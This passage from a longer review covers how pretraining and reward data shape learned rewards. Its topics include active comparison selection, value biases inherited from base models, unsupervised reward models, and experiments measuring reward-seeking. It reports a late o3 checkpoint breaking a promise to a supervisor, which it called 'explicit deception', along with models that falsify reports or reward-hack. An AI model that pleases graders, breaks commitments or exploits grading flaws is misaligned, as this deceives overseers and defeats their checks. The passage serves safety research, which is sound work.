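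Most of the model's ability presumably came from pretraining, since 26 bytes can't hold both the rules of arithmetic and a grasp of English. Larger models also needed smaller changes to get close to their best scores. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained further to follow instructions, and Morris and colleagues note evidence that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more adjustable parameters to get the same results.

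*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an adapter with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters, trained on only 100 problems, can match the maths scores of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The adapter learned by imitating that model's probabilities for each token, so it benefited from all the rewards used to train that model. The 100 problems were enough to copy the skill, but that count excludes the reward data needed to learn it.

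Such small changes can have large effects, perhaps because they mostly change how a model uses information it already represents. *Represented but misread*, the study of models that judged whether a person or a machine had written a text, found this pattern in two tests. In the first, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell human from machine writing well, although the models' own answers did not. In the second, on statements containing a negation, several base models' internal states showed almost perfectly which statements were true, but the models didn't use this information in their answers. Further training corrected the answers.

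That supports the superficial alignment hypothesis as a description of what models know, and it fits Wentworth's hope that reward data could point to an existing concept. But it doesn't make the result trustworthy, since only 2,000 labels made a model worse than chance at judging chat messages, as described earlier. Later training also affected more than the last steps of processing. In two models whose intermediate versions were available, the weights responsible were in the early layers.

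### Choosing better questions

Developers can also reduce the reward data they need without adding world data, by choosing more informative comparisons for the reward model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest saving of this kind. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been pretrained and given some training on written examples. In ordinary "offline" RLHF, the starting model writes all the responses, raters compare them, and only then does the reward model train. Their method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it performed as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000.

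The method uses *information-directed exploration* to choose which pairs of responses a rater compares. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, or heads, each of which estimates how likely a rater is to prefer one response to the other. Every head includes a fixed random part, so their estimates tend to differ until training on comparisons brings them closer together. The method selects the pair for which the estimates vary most.

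Suppose 50 heads give response A a 90% chance of winning and the other 50 give it a 10% chance. The rater's answer then provides about half a bit of information about which group is right. If all 100 heads give A a 50% chance, the answer is unpredictable but provides no information about which heads are right. The method would skip that pair, whereas a method that selected pairs with unpredictable answers would choose it.

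In one example, the task was to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The heads' predictions agreed most on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and least on the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Comparing the second pair could teach the reward model something about what raters consider correct. That pair works as a disambiguating example, where the heads represent candidate goals.

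Christiano and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2017, choosing clips on which three reward models disagreed, and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Better choices don't explain the whole tenfold saving in the newer experiment, since updating the models continually while choosing pairs at random also did much better than offline RLHF. Continual updating also improves the questions, because raters compare responses that the current model writes rather than ones it no longer writes.

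Asghari and colleagues also project that one million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold saving. To get this number, they fitted a curve to each method's results,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to the data. They had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, so a billion comparisons is 5,000 times more than they could test. A small error in the fitted b for offline RLHF would change the projected saving a great deal.

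The raters were simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments. The model scored the two responses, and the choice between them was drawn at random, with probabilities given by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores. Real raters may not follow this formula. A method that selects informative pairs could also favor the pairs that people find hardest to judge.

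The same simulator supplied the comparisons and evaluated the final results, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn the simulator's preferences. If those preferences favor confident mistakes, the more efficient method should also need fewer comparisons to learn to make them.

### Which experiments vary the world data

Asghari and colleagues compared only methods that started from the same pretrained model, so the tenfold saving doesn't measure the benefit of world data. Pretraining may still have made the saving possible. The heads use features that the model learned earlier, and in the experiments on bird photographs, choosing which examples to label helped only pretrained networks. However, nobody ran the new method on a network without pretraining.

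| Experiment | What the researchers varied | World data |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Number, source and timing of comparisons | No pretraining in any run |
| Konyushkova and colleagues | Labels, with and without unlabelled recordings | Varied by itself |
| Zhou and colleagues | Number, variety and quality of examples | Fixed for each base model |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Number and type of examples, and the base model | Varied along with model size and design |
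| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Program length, and random or pretrained weights | Varied by itself in the comparison with random weights |
| Morris and colleagues | Number of adjustable parameters, and the starting model | Varied along with model size and design |
| Asghari and colleagues | Choice of comparisons and method of training | Fixed |

Comparing counts from different rows can be misleading because the tasks differ. Christiano and colleagues needed 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game without pretraining, and Asghari and colleagues used nearly 20,000 for a pretrained chatbot. The chatbot has to handle requests about everything from coding to reading comprehension, so its higher count doesn't mean that pretraining increased the number of comparisons needed.

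Only two of these experiments change the world data and nothing else. The robot arm experiment measures how many labels the recordings saved, but the recordings came from the same basket, arm and kinds of task as the labels, so they were clearly relevant. The comparison with random weights tests pretraining on general text, whose relevance is less certain. Pretraining made it possible to reach a good score with the available task data, but the experiment didn't measure how many more examples a network without pretraining would have needed.

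Neither experiment tested what the system would do when getting a high score conflicted with the designers' intentions. To measure that, researchers could train reward models from base models that differ only in how much text they were trained on, use the same comparisons for all of them, and count how many each needs before it gives the intended answer in cases where candidate goals imply different answers. The count might not fall steadily with more text, since some comparisons may be needed to correct preferences that a reward model inherits from its base model.

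## What the base model adds to a learned reward

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it already contains what that model learned from text before it is trained on any comparisons. This includes concepts that make raters' judgments easier to learn, but it can also include unintended preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten public reward models. All ten rank highly on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Four are based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

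### Freedom or love

The researchers use a method called *exhaustive token search*. They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", try every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens by score. Earlier work used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The highest-scoring tokens were variations of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one.

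To test whether this reflected a broader pattern, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. *Agency* words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For this larger test they scored only words from their lists, because each word requires a separate run of the reward model.

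Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the models differ in what they rate as good, since a general tendency to rank certain words higher would have shifted the rankings the same way for both questions. The evidence from a second list, of words about morality, is more mixed. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to "best", while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference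 went in the same direction for "worst", so part of it may come from a tendency to rank those words higher whatever the question.

### The difference between two models as a reward

The same pattern appears in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each of 82 nouns as an answer. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the base models. The base model result matters because the reward data used in instruction tuning could otherwise have explained the difference. The result doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible, since the two models differ in size and design as well as in training text.

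The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Ideally, training a model π₁ on a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for drifting, multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to give a new model π₂. Solving for the reward of response y to prompt x gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. This is the *implicit reward* that would turn the first model into the second. It exists for almost any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other.

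Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 20% of the time and Llama does so 60% of the time. With β set to 1, the implicit reward for going from Gemma to Llama scores "Freedom" at log 3, or about 1.1. But a junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in 100 million under Llama would score 9.2, although both models would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.44, and the junk token scores almost zero.

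They checked this measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words scored highest.

In a ranking of 85,517 tokens by their change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Larger models presumably know more about what people value, but that did not bring the two families closer together on this question.

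### How many comparisons it takes to change an inherited preference

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and comparisons. Some runs used Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons, and others used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection.

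In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. Training on the comparisons moved the two reward models closer together. It raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while it raised the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

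| Base models compared | Comparisons used in training | Gap in agency and communion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Llama and Qwen | Up to 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, public models | More than 630,000 | Large |

Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork, and may have widened. The public models in the last row came from a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which might also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to find out.

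They also point out that they tested only two dimensions of value in these runs, and that correcting many at once could take more data. Their reward models had only two or three billion parameters, and the answers were single words. In the earlier work, searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens found similar patterns.

The figure of about 100,000 also depends on what the comparisons are about. General collections contain many comparisons about matters such as whether code works, and probably few that bear on freedom and love. To take made-up numbers, suppose a reward model starts with odds of a thousand to one in favour of communion, while raters favour agency in 75% of the comparisons that bear on the question. An ideal learner would reach even odds after about 13 of these relevant comparisons. If only one comparison in 8,000 is relevant, developers would have to collect about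 100,000 to get those 13. A preference that a few disambiguating examples could correct might therefore persist despite a very large amount of other reward data.

A closed gap also doesn't show that the reward is right, because two reward models can agree on something their designers don't want. Designers may not even have a view about whether freedom is better than love, in which case the base model determines which one the reward favors.

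Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried targeted comparisons on a different set of preferences. They rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, and compared the scores of four Skywork-trained reward models with people's judgments. The scores conflicted with the majority of raters' judgments in 39.4% of cases.

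The reward data was partly responsible for the unwanted preferences. In a sample of the Skywork data, when only one of two responses used a list format, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Such preferences can therefore come from labels as well as pretraining, and this experiment doesn't separate the two sources because all four reward models also started from either Gemma or Llama.

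Bharadwaj and colleagues then added comparisons in which they rewrote the rejected response to contain one of the faults. Disagreement with raters fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models already favoured flattering responses less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. Targeted comparisons can be efficient, but developers have to know which preferences are wrong and in which direction.

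### When only the random seed differs

Llama and Gemma come from different companies, but much smaller differences in pretraining also affect the reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and which sample of the same text collection they trained on. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy for each of three tasks, giving 25 per task and size.

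These reward models were nearly equally accurate on data like their training data. At the largest size, they predicted 69.2% of people's choices between chatbot replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. The reward models disagreed more when the researchers used one of them for RLHF, which moved the language model's responses further from those that people had compared.

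The comparisons had therefore left the reward partly undetermined, and random differences in pretraining determined the rest. A preference that changes with the random seed can't be evidence of what people want, so Eisenstein and colleagues tried to remove such preferences by averaging the scores of several reward models. They generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model, used for evaluation, scored these summaries above the original language model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when the choice used the average of five reward models from one pretraining run, and 90% when the five came from different pretraining runs.

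Averaging reward models doesn't remove the errors they all share. About 8% of the replies in the chatbot data were in a list format, but after RLHF with the averaged reward, roughly half of the language model's replies used one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this with a theorem. As developers add reward models, the models' independent errors cancel out and training approaches the best behaviour for the average reward, even if that average is biased.

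Averaging many Llama-based reward models would therefore do little to reduce a preference for agency that they all inherited. Adding Gemma-based models would move the average towards communion, but there is no reason to expect the midpoint between two companies' models to match what the designers want.

### Reward models without human labels

Inherited preferences can also greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Some researchers now train reward models with no human comparisons, on the theory that text already contains much of what the comparisons would teach. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages of mathematical web text in two and used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model to score each opening's true continuation above those of other openings. On the second version of RewardBench, training on 11 million tokens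 raised accuracy by up to 7.7 percentage points on average and 16.1 on mathematics. Scores also rose on safety questions, although the training text was mathematical.

When the researchers cut the passages only at the ends of sentences, the average gain was 0.8 points instead of 7.7. They think this is because the rejected continuations then tended to come from unrelated passages and were easy to recognise. Cutting mid-sentence left more rejected continuations from the same document, so the reward model had to learn finer distinctions.

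Fan and colleagues also used one of these reward models, built from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, to train Llama 3.2 3B on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. Training with two reward models whose developers had used 26 million curated comparisons gave 41.9% and 43.9%. But the same Qwen model with an untrained scoring layer gave 39.9%, so most of the improvement didn't come from learning to recognise true continuations. The researchers present their method as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback, not to replace it.

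Other methods use unlabelled data differently. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrain a reward model to score the difference between two policies. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train one without human labels or known answers to judge each step of a chain of reasoning. Their model was up to 15 percentage points better at finding the first mistake than a language model prompted as a judge.

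*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of labels saved. Its reward model first learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without labels for which is better, and then learns from comparisons. With 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it predicted people's choices 75.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 available comparisons. The roughly thirtyfold saving applies only to summary comparisons, because the method had already used general comparisons from a set of 400,000.

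A second experiment is easier to interpret because every reward model in it learned from the same number of labelled comparisons of summaries, 5,000.

| Unlabelled response pairs used first | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

The last three rows use equal amounts of unlabelled data and differ only in how relevant it is. Their results support the view that world data helps when its structure is linked to the goal, although even the unrelated pairs helped considerably. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with raters on familiar kinds of summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what the reward model would do where raters and designers disagree.

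Whether inherited preferences reduce the total number of labels depends on how often they are right. If a reward model starts with even odds between two goals, about 13 relevant comparisons at 75% accuracy bring the odds to a thousand to one in favour of the intended goal. A base model that already favours the intended goal at those odds saves all 13 comparisons, while one that favours the rival at the same odds raises the number needed to about 26. Pretraining probably saves many labels overall on matters like relevance and correct arithmetic, where nearly everyone who writes or rates text wants the same thing. It saves fewer on disputed values, where developers may not notice that they need more labels.

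### Why the choice of comparisons sets the reward

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to images. They left the weights of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, unchanged and trained a linear head, which multiplies each number in one of the model's internal layers by a weight and adds up the results. For the smallest model, the head had only 2,048 weights. It learned to score a caption from the web above an altered copy, such as one that changed the fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence" from red to blue.

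With the largest model (32 billion parameters), the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging responses about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. It roughly matched GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. Nobody had compared the captions, but the researchers used one labelled benchmark to choose which layer to read. The Qwen models had also been instruction-tuned already, so some earlier reward data may have helped. The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter model itself as a judge on only one benchmark, and it scored 4.7 percentage points higher than the head.

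Li and colleagues prove a result that explains what such training teaches. If a reward model could give any score to any response, the best scores for most of the pairs in their training would be

score(x, y) = (1/β) × log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) + constant,

where p is the probability of a response among the chosen examples, q is its probability among the rejected ones, and β is a fixed scaling factor. This has the same form as the implicit reward, with chosen and rejected examples in place of two language models. The score measures how much a response resembles the chosen examples rather than the rejected ones, and whether it is good matters only to the extent that goodness separates the two groups.

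If correct colours are nine times as common among the chosen captions as among the rejected ones, and β is 1, getting the colours right adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the score. If none of the alterations adds an object, a caption that mentions a dog that isn't there may be just as likely in either group, in which case the mistake does not lower the score. If every rejected caption comes from a different image, the score measures only whether a caption is on the right topic.

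This went wrong when the researchers used people's captions as the chosen examples and a model's captions as the rejected ones. The two groups differed in length and style as well as accuracy. The resulting head scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing would score about 50%, and it tended to pick captions that described things not in the image.

A linear head can't assign any score it likes, so the base model matters too. In the simplest case, the head's weights point in the direction of

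the average over all pairs of (chance that the head still ranks the pair wrongly) × (representation of the chosen response − representation of the rejected one).

The comparisons determine which differences go into this average, and the base model determines the numbers that represent each difference. Changing the base model can reverse a preference. With the same altered captions, the heads on the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models learned opposite preferences about length, so one scored 99.8% and the other 18.7% on a group of benchmark questions where length gives away the answer.

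To test how much the choice of alterations matters, Li and colleagues ranked them by how easily CLIP, a model that matches images to text, could detect the change. They trained one head on the most detectable quarter and another on the least detectable quarter. The heads scored almost the same on one benchmark's main categories (59.7% and 60.3%), but 72.0% and 78.4% on questions about whether a response describes things that aren't in the image. The head that did worse on those questions was 6.6 percentage points better at judging reasoning. A developer who saw only the first pair of scores would have missed these differences.

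Scores on these benchmarks also did not predict how useful a head would be for selecting responses. Li and colleagues had a model write 16 captions for each image and used a head to pick one. Picking with heads trained on altered captions worked no better than taking the model's most likely caption, even though these heads had judged other models' responses well.

They then trained a head on the model's own successes and failures, which automatic checks had labeled. This reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points. The same kind of check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other errors. On VL-RewardBench, the new head scored 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two heads trained on altered captions, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have rejected it.

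## Whether models that know about grading learn to please the grader

A language model trained against a reward model, or any other grader, can learn facts about the grader as well as learn from its scores. Cotra argued that rewards would turn this knowledge into a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, tries to measure whether that happens. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that the model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

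### Why ordinary tests can't tell the two goals apart

Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal, but developers can't remove the grader from a test in the same way, because whatever scores the test is a grader. If they test for honesty, a model that aims to be honest will answer honestly, and so will a model that aims to please the grader and expects the grader to reward honesty. Even a perfect record is therefore no evidence for one goal over the other.

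Developers could instead state in the prompt that the grader prefers something the user doesn't. This sometimes exposes reward-seeking. When a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of text showed a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a conflict as a test. One model reasoned that it should do what the user wanted because the graders would reward that. A model that does what the user wants may therefore still be reward-seeking.

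A model's written reasoning reveals only some of its attempts to please the grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without written reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such awareness doesn't establish reward-seeking, because a model can notice a grader and ignore it.

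### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues test whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. They instil the beliefs by training the model to predict invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, written as if some claim were true. This keeps the beliefs out of the prompt, where the model might take them for a trick. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

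The first experiments used harmless choices of programming style. A programmer can build a list with a loop or a one-line "list comprehension", put text in single or double quotes, and write code that handles errors or stops when one occurs.

Teaching a model one belief about the grader isn't enough to show why its behavior changes. If the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, since graders usually reward what users like. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted comprehensions. The shifts were about equally large whichever authority the documents described, so they didn't show whom the model had learned to please. A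 shorter account for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the documents might make comprehensions come to mind more easily.

The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. They train two copies of the model on equal amounts of text about each. In the first copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f and the other authority D prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

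grader gap = rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time regardless of what anyone prefers has a gap of zero, and a model that follows the other authority's preference has a negative gap.

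Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change, the paper often compares log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), instead of rates. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens of invented text, and the documents contain no scores for its answers.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. They compared four authorities: OpenAI's grader, its leadership, users of AI coding assistants, and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. They tested each of the six pairs of authorities with three style features in both directions, which required 36 trained copies per checkpoint and 144 in all.

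The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three pairings that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the other three. All four checkpoints share the same pretraining, so the growth arose during reinforcement learning.

The rise was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on two other kinds of coding task. Later checkpoints may only be better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The flat results for the other authorities don't fully rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none explained the rise.

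The researchers also tested honesty, since a preference for single quotes is harmless. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
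|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents. So believing that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make it less honest, but believing the opposite made it much more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they mention honesty so often. Since both copies read about honesty, the difference between them matters more than either rate alone. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the difference was similarly small early in training and large later.

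In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, described its own plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and used the tool anyway. The checkpoint had already recalled what its developers wanted, according to the documents, so more world data about their wishes would not have corrected its behavior.

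### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knew in advance what o3 was pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model which authority to serve when the three disagreed, kept the runs in which it complied, and had it rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own aim. They then trained the model on the results.

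On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against the user on comprehensions. But on the other three coding tests, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and separate checks showed that the user version had learned its aim least well. The user version's gaps still moved towards the user compared with the original. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the sign of a small gap doesn't reliably show what a model was trained to pursue.

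The researchers also tested two models they hadn't built. Redwood Research had trained both with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, producing models that *reward-hack*, meaning that they get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. Training on rewards that a model could get by cheating apparently made it more responsive to graders even on comprehensions, a question of style unrelated to cheating. A model can reward-hack without any general tendency to please graders, by using a fixed trick such as marking hard tests to be skipped. But the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that reward-hacks. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model that Redwood had independently judged to have absorbed the hacking less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15.

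*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. The o3 result comes from intermediate checkpoints, so it doesn't measure the o3 that OpenAI released after further training.

The authorities are also partly fictional. The "leadership" in the documents treats double quotes as a matter of core values, and a model that ignores such a strange demand might still respect its developers' real intentions. This objection applies less to the honesty test, since a demand for honesty is much more plausible.

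The definition also covers two different motives. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to keep another aim from being trained away. Both motives produce a positive gap while a grader is present, but they could lead to very different behaviour once no grader has power over the model. A small gap doesn't prove that a model has the intended goal, because a model with an unrelated aim might not care about any of the authorities.

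### How rewards spread a trait

The experiments on o3 and gpt-oss-120b don't explain why rewards would strengthen an interest in graders. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that the final likelihood of a pattern of thought depends on its starting weight and how far it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. The essay compares this to Bayesian updating. Other researchers have worked out the arithmetic more exactly.

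Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how common a trait becomes, and find that it is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can recognise from a response alone,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s,

where s is how much of the trait a response shows and ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. (A trait measured inside the network needs a second term, because its score for the same response can change as the network does.) If each response either has the trait or lacks it, and a share p of responses has it, the covariance is

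p × (1 − p) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it).

Suppose 10% of responses involve reasoning about the grader, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.09 on average and that of the others by 0.99. The share of responses with such reasoning then rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.9 percentage points. This can happen even if nobody rewards reasoning about the grader, as long as it occurs more often in responses that score well for some other reason. If no responses involve such reasoning, it can't spread, however much reward it would have earned.

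A model that has read about reward models and unit tests in its world data can produce at least a few responses that take the grader into account, and reward data can then make those responses more common.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt also contained another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The formula closely accounted for how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. However, the formula is true by definition, and the estimate uses the model both before and after each step, so it explains changes after the fact but doesn't predict which traits will go together with reward.

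*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to forecast changes from the version of a model that exists before reinforcement learning. It considers a common training method, GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For a behaviour that appears in a share π of responses,

gain in log-weight per batch = k × π × (average advantage of those responses),

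where k is a constant of the training recipe and a response's advantage is how far its score exceeds the group's average, on a normalised scale. The log-odds of the behaviour then grow at a rate of about 2k × g × π × (1 − π), where g is the difference in advantage between responses with the behaviour and responses without it.

Because π appears in the formula, common behaviours grow faster than rare ones with the same advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 1% of responses takes about eight times as long to reach half of all responses as one that starts in 10%, and a behaviour that starts in 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. An ideal Bayesian learner would need only about two and three times as many labels, respectively. How likely pretraining makes a behaviour can therefore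 matter far more in reinforcement learning than the arithmetic of candidate goals suggests. The formula may also explain the Olmo result, if that model rarely reasoned about graders before its reinforcement learning or gained little by doing so.

### Why more varied training may not help

More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent, but *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a reason to doubt that it will work for models that know about grading. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

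Suppose developers can run 100,000 training attempts. If they spread these evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 10,000 attempts. If they use 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in only 100. A habit of asking what the grader is checking for can earn reward in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking starts out very unlikely, enough variety makes it dominate by the end of training. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

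Whether models that know about grading learn to please the grader depends on whether what they learn about graders in one environment carries over to others. Good strategies can carry over too. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that probably generalises well without being reward-seeking, and "work out what the developers want and do it" should also generalise. Training on varied environments therefore favours both pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want over narrow tricks. Which of the two gains more depends on the grader's mistakes.

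### When more rewards help

More reward data of the same kind can make a model more likely to learn to please the grader, as the earlier calculation on shared mistakes showed. The rewards distinguish this goal from the intended one only where the grader is wrong, and there they favour a model that predicts the grader's mistakes.

Better graders would slow the growth of reward-seeking. If the grader were wrong on one task in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the advantage of predicting its mistakes would be a tenth as large, and by Beam's formula reward-seeking would grow about a tenth as fast. Reward-seeking can also lower a model's reward when the model guesses wrongly about its grader, although Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce such errors.

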